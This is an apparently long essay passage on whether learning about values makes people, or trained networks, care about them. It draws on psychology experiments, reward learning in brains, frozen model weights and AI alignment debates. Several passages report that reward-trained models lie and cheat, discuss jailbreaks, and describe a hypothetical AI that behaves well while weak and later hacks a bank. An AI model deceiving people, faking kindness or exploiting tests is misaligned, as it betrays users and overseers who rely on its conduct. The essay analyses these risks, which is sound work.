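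The resulting concern is for a particular person, and it can conflict with a value the helper already holds. In a 1995 study, Batson's team told students about Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment to make her more comfortable. Participants could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine her feelings. Those who imagined her feelings had come to care more about her and acted less fairly as a result.

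A woman who imagines how her Muslim neighbour would feel if he broke his fast by mistake may feel sorry for him and stop eating lunch in front of him, without coming to think that she should fast too. Concern for a person often gives people a reason to respect his values, which they can do without sharing them.

### Conversations on the doorstep

Political campaigners have tried to use perspective-taking to change people's attitudes. In deep canvassing, a canvasser talks to a voter for about ten minutes, asks about the voter's experiences and shares a story instead of reciting arguments. The journal *Science* published the first famous study of the method in 2014 and retracted it the next year after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found signs that the data were not genuine.

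Broockman and Kalla then ran their own trial with 501 voters in Miami. Canvassers spoke to some voters about transgender people and to others about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, they asked voters to recall a time when someone judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. Broockman and Kalla found that these conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months.

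In 2020, Kalla and Broockman reported three larger trials with 6,869 voters, mostly about unauthorised immigrants. Conversations that included exchanging stories changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The change lasted at least four months. Conversations that used arguments alone had no detectable effect.

These are better tests of lasting change than the money experiments, because the researchers surveyed voters months later. But the surveys only measured answers to questions, and few voters had to give anything up. It is also unclear whether voters changed because they came to understand an unfamiliar value. A voter who remembers being humiliated at school already knows that humiliation is bad and minds it. The conversation may only have led him to apply that concern to people he had left out.

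### Children, diplomats and migrants

Children learn most of their values from people around them, and they can start to care about a rule almost as soon as they learn it. In 2008, Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed young children a made-up game called "daxing". When a puppet then played it the wrong way, three-year-olds objected and tried to correct it, though they had only just learned the game and the mistake did them no harm. Their protest is one sign that they cared about the rule, but they may have minded mistakes in general more than mistakes at daxing.

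Whether a child keeps a rule when nobody is watching depends partly on how she learned it. In a 1965 experiment, Jonathan Freedman told boys not to play with an attractive toy robot. He warned some of them that he would be very angry if they did, and told others only that it was wrong. Weeks later, another adult left the boys with the robot and didn't forbid them to play with it. Two-thirds of the boys who had been warned of Freedman's anger played with it, compared with 29 percent of the others. Both groups had known the rule equally well. Freedman argued that the boys who were told only that it was wrong couldn't attribute their obedience to fear, so they came to believe they didn't want to play with the robot.

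Children also need to be able to learn from approval and distress, which the two patients with prefrontal damage from infancy apparently couldn't do.

Adults who move to another country already have values, so studying them can show whether new knowledge changes what people care about. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York didn't have to pay parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from more corrupt countries left many more fines unpaid. When the city began to confiscate offenders' diplomatic number plates, unpaid violations fell by almost 98 percent. Most of the diplomats had apparently understood the rule all along but followed it only once the city enforced it.

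Permanent migrants have more reason to change their values. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and his colleagues followed Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent living in Russia, who moved to Finland. After the move, they rated security and concern for all people as more important than before, and power and achievement as less important, but some of this change had reversed two years later. Moving to a new country brings new friends, laws and worries along with new knowledge, so even a lasting change wouldn't show that understanding Finnish values had caused it.

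### Acting towards a value not yet held

Some people set out to acquire a value, which seems paradoxical. If a student already loves classical music, she has nothing to acquire, and if she doesn't, she seems to have no reason to try, except one unrelated to music. The philosopher Agnes Callard addresses this puzzle in *Aspiration* (2018).

In Callard's example, a student enrols in a music appreciation class because she suspects something in music is worth loving. She can't yet hear it, so she gets through the symphonies by promising herself chocolate or thinking of her grade. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. The student knows that chocolate is a poor reason to listen to a symphony, and hopes to replace it with a better one. An ambitious student who wants the grade for its own sake has no such hope. She already knows what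 she wants and may get it without caring about music.

On this account, understanding and caring grow together. The student expects to understand music better as she comes to love it, which is close to McDowell's view that full understanding of a value includes being moved by it. But she has to work for years to love music, and she might fail, because learning facts about it isn't enough.

Benedict's Rule for monasteries requires a novice to hear the whole text read three times in his first year before he decides whether to promise to keep it. The novice is trying to become someone for whom the Rule matters. A historian may know the text better, but the historian's aim is to describe it accurately, and decades of study needn't create a wish to live by it.

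A sceptic could say that the student must already care about something, such as becoming a cultured person, and is only finding a way to achieve it. Callard replies that the student's idea of what she wants changes as she learns, so her earlier desire can't fully explain the value she ends up with. This is plausible for music, but it is less clear that it describes how most people acquire values, since few set out to do so.

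### Understanding people in order to beat them

Many people study others' values with no intention of sharing them. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev personally, advised President Kennedy that Khrushchev might withdraw his missiles if he could claim to have saved Cuba from invasion. To give that advice, Thompson had to understand what Khrushchev would count as success, but this did not make him want the Soviet Union to succeed. Interrogators, poker players and defence lawyers do similar work. So do confidence tricksters, who depend on not being moved by what their victims care about.

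The psychologist Adam Galinsky and his colleagues showed in 2008 that this kind of understanding can help negotiators reach a deal. Students negotiated the sale of a petrol station in which the buyer's highest price was below the seller's lowest, so they could agree only if they discovered each other's interests beyond price. When buyers were asked to consider what the seller was thinking, 76 percent of the pairs reached a deal, compared with 54 percent when buyers considered what the seller was feeling and 39 percent when they did neither.

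In a competition, taking the other side's perspective can make people less fair. In a 2006 study by Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman, groups had to share a limited resource. People who considered the other members' point of view said that a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but then took more than people who hadn't considered it, because they expected the others to be greedy. The effect was weaker when the groups were cooperating. In 2013, Jason Pierce, Galinsky and two colleagues found that perspective-taking also made competitors more willing to deceive.

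Epley's participants are a small-scale example of knowing a value without being moved by it. Thinking about other people improved their judgement of what was fair but made their conduct worse. Professional negotiators and con artists can understand other people's values for a whole career without adopting them, though they may be selected for this. A diplomat who sympathises too much with the other side may be moved to another post, and a con artist who pities his victims may have to quit.

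### Three explanations of why people change

The money experiments suggest that people partly adopt a value by simulating it. This would explain why their preferences drift towards a computer's, why it doesn't matter whether they believe their partner is real, and why learning about one stranger distorts their memory of another. The student who lives with vegetarians would change because she has spent a year predicting what her flatmates will eat.

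Simulation alone leaves several things unexplained. If practice at predicting someone were enough, people who predicted more accurately should shift further, and people should move as readily towards reckless partners as towards cautious ones. Most historians of monasteries would also have partly adopted monks' values by retirement. Simulating other people may still change a person's values, but so weakly that their own habits and friends easily reverse the change.

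People may also adopt values to belong or to win approval. Steven Byrnes developed a version of this idea in two 2025 posts on social drives. He proposes that innate circuits produce "sympathy reward", which makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see her suffer. An enemy's suffering may instead be pleasant. The same circuits produce "approval reward" when a person thinks that someone she likes or admires thinks well of her. Imagining that person's reaction can trigger it, so it can motivate her even when nobody will find out what she did.

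The student would then feel a little pride each time she ordered the lentils, because she pictured her flatmates' approval. After enough repetition, her thought assessors would attach the good feeling to vegetarian food itself. This explains why Thompson didn't take on Khrushchev's aims, why competitors can use what they know about each other coldly, and why children learn readily from their parents. It also fits evidence that people adjust to an audience. *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others* (Seon and Chung, 2025) traces changes in how people gamble under observation to what they have learned about the observer's taste for risk.

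Approval is a weaker explanation for why people shift towards a computer. Byrnes could reply that the circuits respond to anything a person imagines as having opinions. That may be true, but it would make his account very hard to refute unless there were an independent way to tell when the circuits respond.

The remaining explanation is that people discover something they already cared about. On this account, the student had always disliked cruelty to animals but had never connected it with her dinner. This explanation best fits deep canvassing. It also fits the stronger influence of patient and cautious partners, if most people already think they should be more patient and careful than they are. It doesn't fit the children who defended the rules of daxing, and it can't explain why people's patience moved one way and then back on the same day.

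The three processes could all operate in the same person, but they affect the argument from humans differently, because only the simulation explanation makes knowledge itself a cause of caring. If people adopt values to gain approval, someone who learned the same facts without wanting approval would not change her values. If people are only discovering their own concerns, someone who lacked the relevant concern would not gain it by learning those facts.

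### Evidence that would separate them

A good experiment would vary who holds the value while keeping the learning the same. Participants could learn to predict the choices of someone they admire, someone they dislike and an anonymous program until they predicted all three equally well. The researchers would then measure the participants' own choices in private, with real money, on the same day and again a month later.

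If simulation installs values, it should matter little whose preferences people simulate. The shift should depend on how much they practised and how far the partner's preferences were from their own, and it should fade once they stop. If people want approval, they should move towards a partner they admire and perhaps away from one they dislike, and they should move further if they expect to meet the partner again. If they are discovering their own concerns, each person should move in only one direction, whoever the partner is, and a later partner with the opposite preference shouldn't undo the change.

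Telling participants the truth afterwards would also help. Suppose a woman becomes more generous after learning the preferences of a generous partner, and the researcher then reveals that a program chose those preferences at random. If she had discovered a concern of her own, she would have no reason to change back. If she had wanted the partner's approval, she would lose her reason to be generous, unless the feeling had already become attached to generosity itself. If simulation had caused the shift, she might keep giving for a while because her habit of valuation had changed, and be puzzled about why.

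Researchers would need years to test this for moral and religious values. Some universities allocate places on popular courses by lottery, so researchers could compare students who won a place on a course about monastic life with those who applied and lost. They could ask both groups, before the course and five years after it, what they would give up to keep a fast that nobody would check.

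## Lifelong reward in brains and fixed weights in trained networks

The student who gave up meat after living with vegetarians could still feel pride, have a craving or be teased by a friend at any meal after she moved out, and each of these could strengthen or weaken what she had learned to want. A language model stops receiving rewards when its training ends. Its developers fix its weights and release it, and nothing a user does afterwards changes those weights. The model may speak as warmly as the student about sparing animals, but its words depend on training that has ended, while her concern can still change with experience.

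### How a brain keeps its motives going

A brain computes its own rewards, taking the state of the body into account. Fatigue, like hunger, can change what a person finds rewarding, so a puzzle that absorbed her in the morning may be a chore by midnight. Company affects reward too. According to Asterisk, the loneliness circuits that Catherine Dulac's laboratory found in mice are also involved in the livelier interactions of isolated mice when they are reunited. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different group of hypothalamic cells that controls mating by combining the animal's drives with social contact.

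Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. They respond to combinations of features of the fly's internal state and, to some extent, its surroundings. Each kind signals to its own compartments of the structure where the fly learns associations. An animal with this arrangement has many teaching signals that change from hour to hour.

The signals also attach to new ideas throughout life. Marblestone gives the example of laughter. Innate circuits make a baby laugh when she detects a hint of danger but is basically safe, as in peekaboo. Her thought assessors learn to predict that response from more and more abstract situations, until a joke about a tax inspector can set it off. In his conversation with Patel, Marblestone imagines the AI researcher Yann LeCun hearing him describe LeCun's theory badly. The thought triggers shame, which would teach him to be more careful next time,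 although shame evolved long before LeCun or podcasts existed. Adults can therefore come to care about new things by the same process as children.

### How developers train and use a language model

Developers of a typical language model start with random weights and a very large collection of text, which they cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss, the number that training reduces, is

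loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. The developers shift the weights slightly so that p would be higher next time, and at a p of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69. Researchers often convert the average loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it falls from 4 to 2, as if the network had been choosing among four equally likely tokens and now had only two to choose from.

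The largest models still begin with this stage, called pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and proposed that the industry use this measure to pace itself.

A pretrained network continues whatever text it receives, so a rude letter may get a rude continuation. To make it more useful, developers collect people's judgements about which of two replies is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Some use another AI system as the judge. They then adjust the first network's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained network. If training finds the best compromise between score and penalty, the result is

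new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is a reply's score, β sets how heavily the penalty counts, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose the pretrained network answers a confused customer brusquely 80 percent of the time and patiently 20 percent of the time. If a patient reply scores 1, a brusque one scores 0 and β is 0.5, the patient reply's share rises to about 65 percent. A reply that the pretrained network would never have given keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

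Real networks never assign a probability of exactly zero, and training only approximates this formula, but it illustrates a claim that Byrnes (2025) makes in *Foom & Doom 2*. He thinks this kind of feedback mostly favours some pretrained patterns over others and builds few new ones. He gives made-up figures for a network's chance of producing a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after feedback from people or AI, and 30 percent after a further stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as proofs or code that passes its tests. On these figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the improvement. Byrnes adds that his rule of thumb might fail if developers greatly expand the last stage.

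These rewards all come from outside the network, from people who compare replies, the reward model and programs that check answers, none of which take part in an ordinary conversation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from January 2026, points out that telling a model it did a good job doesn't change its weights. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is retrieving notes from a database. The article compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

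### Continual learning in late 2026

Developers keep the weights fixed partly because further training is risky. A network stores its knowledge across all its connections, so training it on something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Brains avoid it partly because the hippocampus stores new events quickly, in patterns of neurons that overlap little, while the cortex changes gradually.

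Continual learning would let a model keep learning without losing what it already knew. In August 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said there was evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

By August 2026, ordinary AI products still did not update their models' weights as they were used. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes continual learning at that time as "entirely explicit", meaning that software selects text files and inserts them into the model's input. The essay presents a model whose weights change every night, after a day's work, as a vision for the future. Google's Titans design updates only a small memory module attached to a larger network. The module changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the core stays frozen.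 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has a commercial interest in that claim, and a cure demonstrated in small networks may not work in large ones.

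Beren Millidge, who writes about goals and runs the technical side of an AI company, is less sure. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked him what technical reason would best explain the absence of superintelligence in 2036. He named a lasting gap between training and the real world, along with a failure to solve continual learning, though he thought this outcome unlikely.

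Tests of whether models improve with practice disagree. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models repeatedly played an obscure wilderness board game and could take notes between games. They did not improve over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert humans. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, had achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers then banned. Those scores are weak evidence that the model was learning the game. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave agents very long tasks with feedback along the way and found that they did improve during a run, with a curve that fitted their progress almost perfectly. The speed of this learning roughly doubled every three months across generations of models. If the trend lasts, notes and feedback may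 let models with fixed weights learn much of what a brain learns by changing its connections.

Periodic retraining is routine, and people easily confuse it with continual learning. *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a guide from the data company Snowflake, explains that "continuous training" usually happens in batches. A schedule or a drop in accuracy triggers a training run, and engineers test the resulting model before it replaces the old one. OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and version 6.2 was out by late November. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged the newer version more intelligent but worse in many practical ways. A new version can thus have different dispositions from the last one, some of which its developers may not have wanted.

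### A learned value with and without reward

A very small model can show what difference the frozen weights make. Let V be how strongly a learner is drawn to something and r the reward it gets on each occasion. After each trial,

V ← V + α(r − V)

This is learning from the reward prediction error, where α is the learning rate and no later value is expected. Suppose the student has come to feel good about ordering the lentils because her flatmates always approved, so that V is 1, and suppose α is 0.1. If the approval stops, r is 0. The first trial then takes V to 1 + 0.1 × (0 − 1) = 0.9, and the second takes it to 0.81. After n trials V is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.35 after 10 trials and 0.10 after 22.

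Freezing the weights amounts to setting α to 0. V then stays at 1 after 22 trials or 22 million.

In the learner that keeps updating, V can also stay at 1, but only if a reward of 1 keeps arriving and so keeps the error at zero. An observer who saw both learners order lentils every day could not tell that one depended on continued approval while the other depended only on its past learning.

Now suppose the lentils start to make the eater ill, so r is −1. The updating learner's value drops below zero on the seventh trial, and it begins to avoid them. The frozen learner's value stays at 1, so it keeps choosing the lentils. If developers retrain it a year later with enough examples of the illness, its value will fall in one step.

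### What the toy case omits

The updating learner loses its values faster than people do. A man who learned as a boy to fold his napkin may still do so at seventy, long after anyone praised him for it, perhaps because he practised it until it no longer depended on the outcome. Sensitisation by an addictive drug can also make a motive outlast reward.

Convictions can last even longer. A dissident may hold to her beliefs through ten years of prison while the guards offer her rewards for giving them up. If she worked like the toy case, her V should fall quickly. Byrnes could reply that r is not zero for her, because the approval she imagines keeps rewarding her. If so, her conviction depends on continuing reward, and a brain that lost its social drives would gradually lose the conviction too. The reply is plausible, but it makes hidden rewards very easy to postulate. An opponent could as easily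 say that some learned values stop decaying.

The toy also leaves out sudden changes without learning, like that of the salt-starved rats.

A language model can adapt within a conversation even though its weights don't change. OpenAI showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could pick up a task from text in its input. If a user mentions that her brother has just died, a good model will drop its cheerful tone for the rest of the conversation. The rule that turns input into output stays fixed, but the input grows as the conversation continues. When the conversation ends, the adaptation is lost unless someone saved a note of it.

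A language model doesn't contain one number for lentils either. Its tendency to recommend them may depend on thousands of weights that also affect its grammar and knowledge of nutrition, and it may recommend lentils to one user and steak to another.

### Whether a frozen network can want anything

The reward theory of desire ties wanting to the signal that drives reward learning. A language model in use has no such signal, so on this theory it has no desires then, although it may have had some during training. Schroeder can say that the mother whose brain stopped learning this morning still cares about her child, because a brain like hers normally learns from her child's welfare. This defence is harder to apply to a released model, because its weights are normally frozen in use.

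Many people would find this conclusion hasty, both for the model and for the mother. HM liked doing crosswords despite his memory loss, so being unable to learn in one way doesn't rule out wanting things.

It is also hard to use "only a disposition" as a criticism, since most human wants are dispositions. We say a sleeping woman still wants to get out of debt, though nothing in her mind represents the debt at that moment, because of what she would do and feel on waking. If a network with fixed weights reliably acts to bring about some result across many situations, it has a disposition of the same general kind. Past reward produced that disposition, but this doesn't count against it, since past reward helped produce the woman's too.

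Anscombe's shopper offers a better test. An AI agent working on a program may run the tests, see one fail and fix the code. It changes the world to fit its goal, as the shopper fills his cart to match his list. But the goal usually comes from the user's instructions, and different instructions would have given the agent a different goal. To decide whether it cares about anything for its own sake, we would have to find results it pursues whatever its instructions, even when this hinders its progress on the task.

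Even then, its wants would differ from an animal's. Hunger grows while an animal goes without food and fades when it eats, and Dulac's mice become more eager for company the longer they are alone. Nothing builds up in a language model between conversations, because it does no computation then. If it wants to help people, ten weeks without a user would not make that want stronger. A goal reductionist could accept this difference, since a pattern of behaviour need not rise and fall as animal wants do.

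### Steady values and uncorrected values

Fixed weights let researchers test a version of a model for months and know that users are getting the same one. If the weights changed after every conversation, Transformer notes, malicious users could teach the model to be racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget its training. Byrnes expects future AI systems to learn as they work, and this worries him. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that a system with good intentions at one moment "becomes a different AGI as you run it". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do whatever human minds can.) In his revised introduction, he adds that anyone trying to understand such a system by inspecting its internal workings would have to keep stopping it to look again.

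The human evidence supports this worry. Ropinirole changed what Jo found rewarding, and because her brain kept learning, each parcel may have made the next one harder to resist. A learner with fixed weights would not have changed in this way. Continuing to learn from reward improves a person's values only when the reward is a good guide.

But fixed weights preserve mistakes just as reliably. If training has left a model too willing to flatter, it will flatter in every conversation until its developers notice and retrain it. Byrnes argues that when a learner that keeps updating does something new, its reward function responds and corrects its value function, so the situation is familiar the next time. He allows two exceptions. One is an act that can't be undone, such as rewriting its own reward function, because the correction comes too late. The other is an experience the system deliberately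 avoids, as a person may refuse to try an addictive drug because she doesn't want to want it.

A frozen network gets no such correction while in use, so how well it handles situations its developers did not foresee depends on how well its training carries over. Those situations become more common as the world changes. Snowflake cites research in which performance got worse over time in 91 percent of 128 pairings of models and datasets. Most of these models were presumably simple predictors of things like sales, not language models, but any frozen model can keep producing answers that look valid after the relationships it learned no longer hold.

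Trained models can also be less steady than they look. Jailbreaks are inputs that lead a model to break the rules its developers trained into it, without changing its weights. The student's flatmates needed a year to change her mind about meat, but a cleverly written paragraph may, within seconds, change how a model treats a request. The next user will get the original behaviour again.

Fixed weights keep a model's dispositions from drifting, but they don't make those dispositions good or ensure that they hold in every context. A person whose honesty has survived many temptations is steady in a stronger sense, because she could have changed.

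### Predicting text and learning from people

Byrnes thinks that pretraining differs from any way humans learn, and calls it a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When the next letter in a training document is "a", training makes the network more likely to produce an "a" in that context. In people, perceiving and doing are separate. Someone who hears a friend say a word may get better at predicting the sound, but to say the word she has to send commands to her own mouth, and the sound doesn't specify those commands.

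On Byrnes's account, people imitate one another because they want to. A boy may take up skateboarding because someone he admires skateboards, and may drop it if someone he despises takes it up. The songbird fits this account, since its own dopamine cells signal how well its attempts went. A pretrained network needs no desire to imitate. Byrnes suggests that this explains why people say a language model "hallucinates" when it makes up the title of a book. Its output is more like a perception of what the text probably contains than a lie or a guess.

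Marblestone also told Patel that a language model natively predicts only the next token from the ones before, whereas any area of the cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part. For example, a person who hears the end of a sentence can fill in a word she missed in the middle. A language model can do this too, but it has to learn it as a skill.

The money experiments suggest that the gap is not absolute. People drifted towards a partner they had learned to predict, which looks like a weak human version of observation shaping behaviour without a wish to imitate. But the drift was modest and easily reversed, while pretraining produces nearly everything a language model can do.

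Anscombe's detective keeps a list that only records what a man buys. Suppose she learns to write the list before he shops, and a delivery company starts bringing whatever she writes. Butter will arrive, though she has no interest in butter. Pretraining similarly makes a network good at predicting what all kinds of people would write, and releasing the network lets those predictions affect the world. On one reading, the network is still like the detective and doesn't care about what its words bring about. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defends this reading in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, which argues that simulating something doesn't usually turn a predictor into the thing it predicts. A chatbot's kind words would then hide something that isn't much like a person.

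On the opposing view, a network that predicts people well enough has to reproduce much of what makes them act. If the shop runs out of butter, a predictor can't rely on memorised past purchases, but it will write "margarine" if it has learned why the man wants butter. A workable way to predict grief, loyalty and indignation across billions of documents may be to contain something that functions like them. The network would then acquire human concerns along with human knowledge. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* presents this dispute as a dialogue in which a pessimist compares a language model to an alien actress playing human parts, and his questioner doesn't find the comparison compelling.

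Byrnes accepts much of the counterview for present systems. He writes that human-like desires "come along for the ride", because they underlie the human behaviour that the network copies, and he thinks this is why current models mostly seem nice. Kind behaviour in human writing is seldom the first stage of a betrayal, so a network that copies it usually copies sincere kindness. But human writing also contains swindlers, and the network copies their behaviour too. Human feedback can't reliably remove it, because a swindler who is being kind for now earns the same score as someone who is sincerely kind.

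Byrnes therefore focuses mainly on the last stage of training, where the network earns reward for completing tasks by any means that work. He expects this stage to increase the share of behaviour that only looks kind, and cites users' reports that models trained this way lie and cheat more than earlier ones. Part of his case is a general argument, and he concedes that some of the cheating came from faulty tests, which developers can fix. The disagreement now depends largely on how much of a model's behaviour still comes from imitating people. If Byrnes is right, imitation will account for less of it as developers rely more on reward, and the concerns that carried over from human writing will shrink too.

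## Whether humans are a good analogy for networks trained end to end

A brain produces its own rewards throughout its life, while a released language model usually receives none. Premise 4 of the argument from humans allows for differences like this, because it requires only that networks trained end to end resemble brains in the respects that matter. Which respects matter depends on what someone is using the human case to prove.

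### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim is that an integrated system, meaning one with no separate store of goals, can know about something without caring about it. A stronger claim is that this often happens. The strongest is that it will happen by default in trained networks, so developers who took no special steps to prevent it would get a system that understood human values but was indifferent to them.

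The weakest claim needs only one sound example, and the historian of monasteries is a good one. EVR and patients with early frontotemporal dementia may also be examples. The salt-starved rats show the separation between knowing and caring only for a taste.

People commonly understand other people's values without sharing them. A schoolteacher in Leeds may know what matters to Hindus, Spartans and stamp collectors and share none of it. But it is unusual for people to know the values they grew up with and not care about them. Estimates based on Hare's checklist put psychopathy at about 1 percent of adults, and most other people care at least a little about honesty and kindness.

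It isn't obvious which of these comparisons suits a network. Indifference to human values would be normal if a network learns about them as the historian learned about monks, but rare if it learns them as a child learns from her family. A network trained on text learns from documents, as the historian did, but like the child, it has no earlier values of its own.

No survey of people can establish the strongest claim, because how often people are indifferent depends on drives that networks may not have. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why people care and give a reason to think that networks will lack whatever makes people care.

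### An agent without social drives

Byrnes offers such an explanation in *Two subsystems*. He thinks that a brain-like AI would need some innate drives to become intelligent, probably including curiosity and perhaps a tendency to attend to people and language. Typical people also have drives that intelligence doesn't require, such as hunger, fear of spiders and whatever lies behind sympathy, guilt and loyalty. A programmer could also invent drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a particular bank account's balance.

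He concludes that intelligence doesn't require social drives, partly because he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well. They understood language, maths and science, and could carry out elaborate plans. If an AI could do everything they could, he says, people would call it an AGI. He adds that people with autism, people with schizophrenia and a woman known as SM, who has no amygdala, are also generally intelligent, although their social drives differ greatly.

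Byrnes expects AI researchers to take the shortest route to a powerful system by copying the learning subsystem, adding the few drives it needs and giving it a goal that is easy to program. Nobody knows how the brain implements sympathy, and researchers could build an AGI without finding out. The resulting system would understand ethics as a sociopath does, well enough to pass a quiz, but would have no reason to act ethically except as a means to something else. It might be even less like ordinary people than a sociopath is, since the sociopaths Byrnes knew had some social drives. An AI that wanted a larger bank balance might earn money honestly while it was weak, then hack the bank once it could.

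More teaching might not help. Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes attempts to teach psychopaths empathy that only made them better at faking it. One teacher said the class had become a "finishing school". Appeals to self-interest, especially the wish to stay out of prison, seem to have worked better on the most destructive offenders. These reports are anecdotal, but they fit the idea that teaching adds knowledge without adding concern. Prison also works as a threat only because other people are strong enough to lock the offender up, and they may not be strong enough to confine a very capable AI.

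Byrnes does not apply this comparison to language models. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he calls them and agents built on reward learning "profoundly different algorithm classes" and says that nobody can extrapolate from one to the other. When a reader asked whether helpful chatbots show that developers know how to make an AGI helpful, he replied that the chatbots are irrelevant. By the same reasoning, we can learn little about chatbots from sociopaths. Byrnes's case therefore supports premise 4 only for systems that get most of their motives from reward. The analogy with people should fit better as developers rely more on reward.

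Indifference to human values is also not dangerous in itself. Jeff Hawkins, who develops AI based on the cortex and divides the brain much as Byrnes does, argues that a copy of the cortex alone would have no goals and do no more harm than a map on a table. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build only a cortex, since an AGI will also need some source of motivation. On both views, an isolated cortex could know every human value without caring about any of them. It becomes a threat when someone gives it a goal that conflicts with human welfare.

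The weakest part of Byrnes's comparison is its assumption that sociopaths understand morality but don't care about it. The experiments with psychopathic prisoners leave open whether such people understand why moral rules matter or have only learned which acts other people condemn. If they lack that understanding, an AI without social drives might lack it too. The AI would then be a poorer example of knowing without caring, but no more likely to be kind.

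### Crude rewards and human values

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope draw a more hopeful conclusion from people. Their approach, shard theory, treats human values as learned within a lifetime, and they are trying to work out how developers could guide a similar process in AI. They argue that people are the only observed case of general intelligences acquiring values, so whatever makes people care about their friends, or makes some people care about animals, must work in at least one kind of learner. They conclude that researchers should study it instead of treating human kindness as an accident of evolution.

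Proponents of the analogy emphasize that the brain's innate rewards are crude. The genome can't contain a circuit for a particular daughter, yet most parents come to love their own children. Most people would also refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure if it killed someone they loved. So they value the person, and not just the rewards through which they learned to. If simple rewards can produce such values, developers may not need to write human ethics into a reward function, which nobody knows how to do.

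Differences between people provide further support. Picking the most caring person in a thousand takes about ten bits of selection, because ten halvings reduce 1,024 people to one. If so little selection separates an unusually kind person from an ordinary one, the process that produces kindness probably has room to go further. Defenders of this view compare kindness to flight. No bird can lift a ton, but aircraft can, using the same aerodynamic principles.

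Byrnes could accept much of this and still object that the rewards aren't crude in the way that matters, because they include approval and sympathy, which evolution shaped for life in groups. On his view, a learner without them wouldn't come to love anyone. The two patients with brain damage from infancy support him only weakly, because they may have been unable to learn from any reward, social or not.

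People also tend to be less kind when they have much more power than others. Most people do less for animals than for other people, and someone who had been able to defeat every opponent since childhood would probably not grow up kind. Parents' love for their helpless babies is an exception, but there is a particular evolutionary reason for it.

*My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) gives premise 4 some of its strongest support by arguing that brains and the best AI systems learn in similar ways. Both build a model of their surroundings mostly by prediction, and a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning then directs what they do. Most AI researchers weren't trying to copy the brain, so Pope takes the resemblance as a sign that few other methods work. Accepting premise 4 doesn't commit anyone to pessimism, though. Pope estimated the chance of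 an AI catastrophe at only about 5 percent, while Byrnes, who rejects the analogy for language models, is far more worried.

Pope also points out that developers can more easily give a network a tendency when there is plenty of data demonstrating it. Human writing contains countless examples of people acting on human values and almost none of anyone single-mindedly trying to duplicate a strawberry, so he expects a network to pick up human values far more easily than an arbitrary goal. The text that teaches a network about a value also shows people acting on it, which is a reason to doubt that networks will by default know about human values without caring about them. But the same text shows people swindling others, so developers still have to select the conduct they want.

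### The argument from evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to a trained AI system and natural selection to its developer. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the book uses evolution to warn against the intuitive idea that selecting AIs for friendly responses will produce friendly AIs.

Natural selection favours genes that lead to more copies of themselves. An organism's success at this is its inclusive genetic fitness, which counts its own offspring and its contribution to the offspring of relatives. Selection gave people appetites for sugar, sex, status and children because these led to more copies of genes in the environment where people evolved. People now understand how selection works, but they still don't pursue fitness for its own sake. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* observes that nobody deliberately pursuing fitness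 would eat a cookie unless they were starving. It compares an organism to a toaster, which makes toast but contains none of its designer's intelligence and won't redesign itself to make better toast.

Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, uses two hypothetical offers to test the claim that people care about fitness. One would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanical calculation that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. The other would kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as efficiently as possible. A creature that cared only about fitness would accept both, but Soares expects nearly everyone to find the second abhorrent.

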